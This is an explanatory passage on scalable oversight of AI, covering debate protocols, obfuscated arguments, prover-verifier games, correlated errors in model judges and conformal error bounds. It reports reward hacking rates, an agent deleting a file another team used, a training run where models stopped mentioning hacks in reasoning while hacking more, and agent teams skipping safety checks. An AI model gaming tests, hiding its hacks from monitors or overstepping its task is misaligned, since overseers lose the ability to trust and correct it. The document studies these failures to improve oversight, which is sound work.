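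OpenAI's formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a mathematical object received the most careful examination of this kind. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts. In early November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in Lean matched the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use.

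Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" because it did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to formulate stronger tests, which the construction passed. The members also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on.

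## Asking AI systems for evidence that a weaker checker can judge

A proof checker such as Lean can judge proofs by systems far more capable than itself because it checks every step mechanically. Most other AI output cannot be checked as thoroughly. Tests can only partly check a program that an AI system writes. A research plan or a ten-year forecast has no reference result to compare it with, and no program can reliably tell a good one from a bad one. A person has to judge it, and that person may know less about the subject than the system does.

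*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes too much of people's time to do often. In its example, an office-cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. People in the office could say what they have lost, but the robot can't keep asking them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) applied the term to systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. This problem is harder because someone supervising a better mathematician might never get a reliable answer, while the office workers could settle any case given time.

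Even a partial check can let AI systems do useful research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce deception and other faults in models, and scored the results on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The team chose these faults partly because they could use a benchmark to tell whether a fix worked. They name scalable oversight itself as a task that is hard to supervise.

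### From certificates to debates

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, defines precisely what a weak judge can check. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of questions for which every yes answer has a certificate that an efficient judge can check. For example, the factor 89 is a certificate that 8,633 is not prime, because the judge can divide and get exactly 97. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares such a certificate to a proof in a book, which readers can check but can't ask the writer questions about.

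Some questions have no obvious short certificate. If a system reports the number of primes below a trillion, the judge can't check the answer by looking at it, and a list of the primes would have about 38 billion entries.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems, here Alice and Bob, should argue in front of the judge. Let H be the judge's efficient procedure, which ends in yes or no. If only Alice speaks, the answer to a question q is yes when

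there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes.

This is NP, with x as the certificate. If Bob can reply with y, the condition becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Alice now needs a claim that holds up against every possible reply, and each further round adds another layer of replies to answer. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

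Counting primes is one example. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count.

| Range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
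| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to confirm that the counts add up and then test whether 15 is prime. Alice can't hide an error by dividing the total differently, because if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. A debate over a trillion numbers would take 40 rounds.

Nicely tracked down the Pentium's error by the same kind of halving, though the debate papers don't draw this parallel. They build on complexity theory, including research on checking computations delegated to an untrusted machine. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes one such method. When two parties disagree about a program's outcome, a binary search finds the first step they dispute, and a referee runs only that step. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that a related protocol is in commercial use. The closest link to numerical computing is *Essentially optimal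 interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), which treats certificates for matrix calculations as a dialogue between a prover and a verifier.

In theory, one prover can be enough. In an interactive proof, an efficient verifier questions a single powerful prover, often choosing the questions at random, much as Freivalds' test uses a random vector. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such proofs also cover all of PSPACE. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that this result requires an exact mathematical definition of the problem. It no longer holds when the computation relies on a black box such as human judgement, which gives answers but can't be examined from inside. Debate still works then, because Bob can point to one disputed judgement and a person can make it.

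Irving and colleagues describe the PSPACE results only as analogies. Whether debate works with people and trained models depends on their central claim, an assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

The 2018 result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what can go wrong without it. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be extremely hard to factor, is prime. She picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob can use a standard test to show that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false, but he would have to know something about the factors to say which. In the prime-counting debate he could recount each half, but here he can't tell which half to dispute,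 so he can't begin the search.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They doubt that the RSA example would defeat a debate, because the judge might see that factoring is much harder than running the test. But in experiments with human debaters, they found that a dishonest debater could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. Checking steps at random helps little, because it will probably miss a single mistake in a long argument. They concluded that debate may justify trust only in arguments short enough to search thoroughly, or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes.

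In doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a step that looks wrong, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with an unlimited amount, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The drawback is how much Alice has to write. For a large change to a program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works.

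People also disagree in their judgements, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version that uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study, claiming that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, a group of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The method requires that a small shift in individual judgements change the final probability by at most K times the size of the shift. Numerical analysts would recognise K as a kind of condition number, though the paper calls it a Lipschitz constant.

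The number of judgements is constant for a given K, but it can be large. It is proportional to K², and if K is 1, the formula in the paper gives about 20 million judgements of the one disputed step. The team also proved the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement to write everything out. Alice breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability. Alice must then choose one claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA example, Bob could give both of Alice's claims a probability of 50 per cent. Alice would need to know something about the factors to show that either estimate was wrong, so the obfuscated argument fails.

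This rule can also defeat correct arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all true and all necessary, and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, his figures imply only a 37 per cent chance that all are true, and Alice would gain almost nothing by disputing any single figure. The protocol therefore accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. An honest Bob can still defeat an unstable false argument, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe.

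An earlier version of this paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, which depend on the outcomes of other claims, instead of the probability of each claim on its own. Three of the authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Evidence from a single model

Debate assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and return to a single prover. Their method works when a result is robust, meaning that it would not change if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the judgements, while the prover shows that the rest of the computation is right. If a result can tolerate errors in 1 per cent of judgements, about 300 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding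 an error when more than that are wrong.

No such method can cover every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that if the result depends on every judgement, the verifier may have to check all of them. They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer, which helps only if those people don't make the same mistake.

In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which give an answer and then use an interactive proof to convince a verifier that the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues explain that the verifier will almost certainly reject a wrong answer, whatever the model does. Training affects how often the model can prove its correct answers, and that rate is guaranteed only on average over a typical set of inputs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that people have to write the verifier by hand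 and that the method applies to computations that already have an interactive proof. Forecasts have no such proof, so the method doesn't apply to them.

Prover–verifier games train the verifier as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. Training succeeds completely if the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and convincing and no sneaky prover can get a wrong one accepted. But this definition of success covers only sneaky provers from the same family of models, so a more capable model might still fool the verifier.

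Models trained to give easily checked solutions gave fewer correct answers than models trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026) separate the two goals in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver for accuracy, then train a second model to rewrite its solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. The second model plays much the same role as the code that produces certificates in LEDA, although a language model's rewritten solution is much weaker evidence than an odd loop in a graph.

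### Experiments with weaker judges

Irving and colleagues' first experiment in 2018 used images of handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was a small program that could see only a few pixels. When two AI players took turns revealing six pixels, each arguing for a different digit, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when it saw six random pixels.

Later experiments used language models and often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse with a consultant when researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time. That assignment makes debate look better than it would against a consultant that chose its own answer. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of the benefit probably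 came from the debaters quoting useful passages.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic using the same model could agree or disagree. A weaker model, acting as judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The team used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with solutions that a program could check. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

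| Task | Strong model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

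The two small changes are indistinguishable from zero, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A good critic could name an input that would make a program fail, which is a certificate that the program is wrong.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it recognised correct solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often when there was a critic. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

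Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the theory, the extra power of debate comes from many rounds, but here almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first response. The experiment did not test whether more rounds would help during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made models less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly. The paper leaves tasks without automatic checks to future work.

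Other recent results depend heavily on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent. The evidence for either change is fairly weak, and the drop could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having the two advisers work through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average but reduced two stronger judges' results by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent.

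A checker doesn't always have to be stronger than the model it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended factual questions, a stronger checker did better, probably because it had learned facts that the model being checked had not.

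Research is one of the areas where people most need help with checking. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate was little or no better than a single AI judge at detecting sabotage of AI safety research.

Another approach trains the strong model on a weaker one's judgements without requiring evidence from it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes how, in 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on answers from a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model did better than its supervisor and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. But with this method, a user can't tell whether the stronger model has corrected its supervisor on a particular question or copied a mistake.

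### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the supervised system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave every model an Elo rating in each role. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, an overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

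1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The team then fitted lines that relate these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. From the lines they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
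| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate shows almost no benefit from oversight at this gap, even though it looks by far the best. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games.

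These figures are already based on the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Three steps that each have an 80 per cent chance of success would all succeed only 51 per cent of the time.

Some of the trends were more encouraging. On the main debate test, better models made better judges but no more persuasive debaters. In the programming game, stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. However, the researchers had instructed the models to deceive, and a system trained to deceive might be better at it. They also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

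AI companies may not yet depend on these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, expects better graders to help with the next few generations of models. But according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligent system.

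## Where redundancy, testing and error bounds fit AI less well

Formal proofs and debates try to put an AI system's output into a form that a weaker judge can check, but much everyday supervision of AI uses simpler methods. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes one language model checking another as a default tool of oversight, and developers also rely on test suites and measured error rates. These methods all have counterparts in numerical computing, where they depend on three conditions that usually hold for hardware. Two worn-out chips seldom have the same defect, a chip does not adapt to its test, and everyone agrees what 2 divided by 3 is. Language models often violate all three.

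### Models that make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs fail together far more often than chance would explain. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested language models for the same effect using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The first had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the second had 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with about 13 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

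A model that grades without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51 per cent correct against the smaller Qwen model's 41. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After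 the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a φ of 0.391 for nine models from seven families, which makes the panel worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

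Kohli tested whether the shortfall arose because some questions are hard for everyone. Grouping the questions by how much people disagreed about them accounted for only 7 per cent of it, and finer groups still left at least two-thirds unexplained on every dataset. But the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible answers.

Correlations between pairs can also hide how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions:

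| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models shares exactly one error, so the pairwise figures are identical. But in the first case, every question gets a correct answer from at least one model. In the second, all three models get question 1 wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers can produce the correct one.

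*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) looked for such joint failures among 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of language models predicted a joint failure rate of 2.3 per cent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. A few mistakes in the answer key would also look like joint failures.

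None of this makes a second model useless. Chen found that at equal quality, a group of models with less similar errors did better than a group with very similar ones. The danger lies in treating the second model as independent. If one model accepts a fraction p₁ of false claims and another accepts p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

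If one model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and a second in 5 per cent, both are wrong on the same case 0.5 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and can be as often as 5 per cent of the time if they are not. Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlations for 15 open models by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. In the example, choosing the second model from another family would reduce the joint error rate from 2.9 to 2.2 per cent. Keeping the same family but halving the second model's error rate would reduce it to 1.9 per cent.

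The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Both members of a same-family pair accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for mixed pairs. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

### Agents that check less in teams

Dividing a job among several agents can weaken checking even if each agent would check its own work carefully. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients the program chose to treat.

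With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gaps for the next two models were 36 and 35 points, and for the two weakest about 1 and 5. Better models don't always make worse teams, however. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

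The researchers then had another model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Each coder had been given one module and tended to stay within it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between them. The same behaviour appeared on the news task but explained the gap less well.

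Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder was responsible for meeting them and could change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

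### Answers shaped by the test

A defective GPU makes the same errors whether or not engineers have a test for them, but a language model's errors can depend on the test. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever earns a high score, so it can also favour answers that the scoring program accepts but that don't do the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often 13 leading models took such shortcuts in multi-step tasks, for example by skipping a verification step. The rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a DeepSeek model. A DeepSeek model trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers, took shortcuts much more often than a closely related DeepSeek model without this further training did on the same tasks.

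In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results for newer models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports reward-hacking rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so a high rate is not inevitable. But a low rate could mean either that a model has stopped taking shortcuts or that it has learned to avoid only the kinds the test detects.

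Google has evidence that training can hide a problem this way. During one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), compares the start and end of the run. Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

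If the signs are a fair measure of the hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The first run was not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

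Checks that a model cannot anticipate are still partly effective. As in Freivalds' test, the checker can make its random choice after the work is finished. Suppose an expert then thoroughly reviews a random 5 per cent of an agent's answers. If 60 answers are bad, the chance that the expert sees none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, however the agent chooses which answers to get wrong. But a single bad answer has a 95 per cent chance of escaping review. The calculation also assumes that the expert recognises every bad answer they review.

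Held-back tests also lose value with use, because developers can select for models that pass them without ever seeing their contents. Suppose a faulty model has a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test by luck. If developers try 20 faulty models and keep any that pass, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent.

Hidden tests may also be a poor way to tell cheating from honest failure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. A language model that judged the agents' work detected clear cases of cheating very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This matters less to someone who only wants a working program, because a program that fails a hidden test is wrong whether the agent cheated or made a mistake.

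### When nobody has defined the right answer

These checks all assume that someone can recognise a right answer. IEEE 754 defines the correct result of a division down to the last bit, so two engineers who disagree about a quotient can settle it. But if someone asks an AI system whether to accept a job abroad, two sensible advisers might give opposite answers, and even years later it may be unclear which was better.

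Even precise instructions can fail as a specification if they can't all be met. In the sepsis experiment, the agents had to treat at least 95 per cent of sepsis patients and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the safety target meant treating at least 27. Treating those 27 and sending everyone else home would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. Within the budget, the program could treat at most 14 patients, or half of those with sepsis.

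Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately made the goals incompatible to see which one the agents would sacrifice. No test can show that a program meets both goals, because no such program exists. They used the single agent's choice as their standard of good behaviour, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of teamwork but doesn't settle how many missed cases are acceptable.

Partial checks are still possible without a full specification. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten, but also both accept the true claim in six of those ten. Those six contradictions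 prove, without an answer key, that both models accepted at least 6 per cent of the false claims.

The other four errors stay hidden because the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent. ELEFUNT's identities could also miss errors that were consistent with each other. Training can make this weakness worse, because a model that has learned to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, however many of its answers are wrong.

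### Error bounds that hold only on average

Wilkinson could bound the error of Gaussian elimination because he knew every step of the method. Nobody has a comparable analysis of how a language model reaches an answer, so researchers use statistical guarantees, which treat the model as a black box and rely on its past performance.

The simplest is calibration. A system is calibrated if 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are true, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is little guide to any one case. In the sepsis test group, where 28 per cent of patients had sepsis, a system that gave every patient a 28 per cent chance of having it would be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whom to treat. Calibration also depends on the group. Only 24 per cent of the patients in the training data had sepsis, so a system that had learned to give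 every patient that figure would be four points too low in the test group.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, gives a range or a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a program estimates how much tax people owe, and an accountant has worked out the correct amount for 19 earlier cases. The method has three steps:

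- List the sizes of the program's 19 errors from smallest to largest.
- Take the 18th, say £180.
- For each new case, give the program's estimate plus or minus £180.

If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined list. In 18 of the 20, the error is no larger than £180, so the range contains the correct amount with at least 90 per cent probability. In general, with n earlier cases and an acceptable failure rate of α, the method uses the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

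This method works for any program, however badly designed. A poor program gets wide ranges, but they are just as likely to contain the correct amount. The method assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any outcome.

A change in who uses the program breaks this assumption. Suppose that after calibration on a large sample, the ranges contain the correct amount for 98 per cent of employees but only 18 per cent of self-employed people, whose taxes are more complicated. If one user in ten is self-employed, overall coverage is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 18 = 90 per cent, as promised. If the mix changes and the program stays the same, the result is:

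| Self-employed users | Ranges that contain the correct amount |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 18% |

Even in the first row, the guarantee holds only as an average over all users, and a self-employed person who relied on it would usually be misled. A numerical error bound applies to each input that meets its conditions, and the user can often check those conditions, for example by estimating the condition number of the equations. The Patriot failed partly because the Army ran it for longer than its designers expected, but anyone could have checked the running time with a clock. A change in the kind of questions people ask an AI system can be much harder to notice.

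Such changes can make tools for supervising AI less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that two models had both accepted. They measured how often it ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 on the kinds of data it was trained on, but between 0.64 and 0.66 on new datasets.

If the tax program were calibrated separately for each group, self-employed people would get wider ranges, and coverage would be at least 90 per cent for both groups whatever the mix. But the developers would have to know in advance which groups matter and have enough solved cases from each. A useful range with a failure rate of α needs at least 1/α − 1 solved cases, which is 9 for one failure in ten and 999 for one in a thousand. A failure rate of one in a billion, roughly the level Butler and Finelli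 considered for aircraft, would need about a billion.

For advice, those known answers would have to come from people's judgements. A 90 per cent guarantee would then mean that the set of answers usually includes the one people would have chosen. If people tend to be wrong about a subject, the guarantee will apply to their wrong answers.
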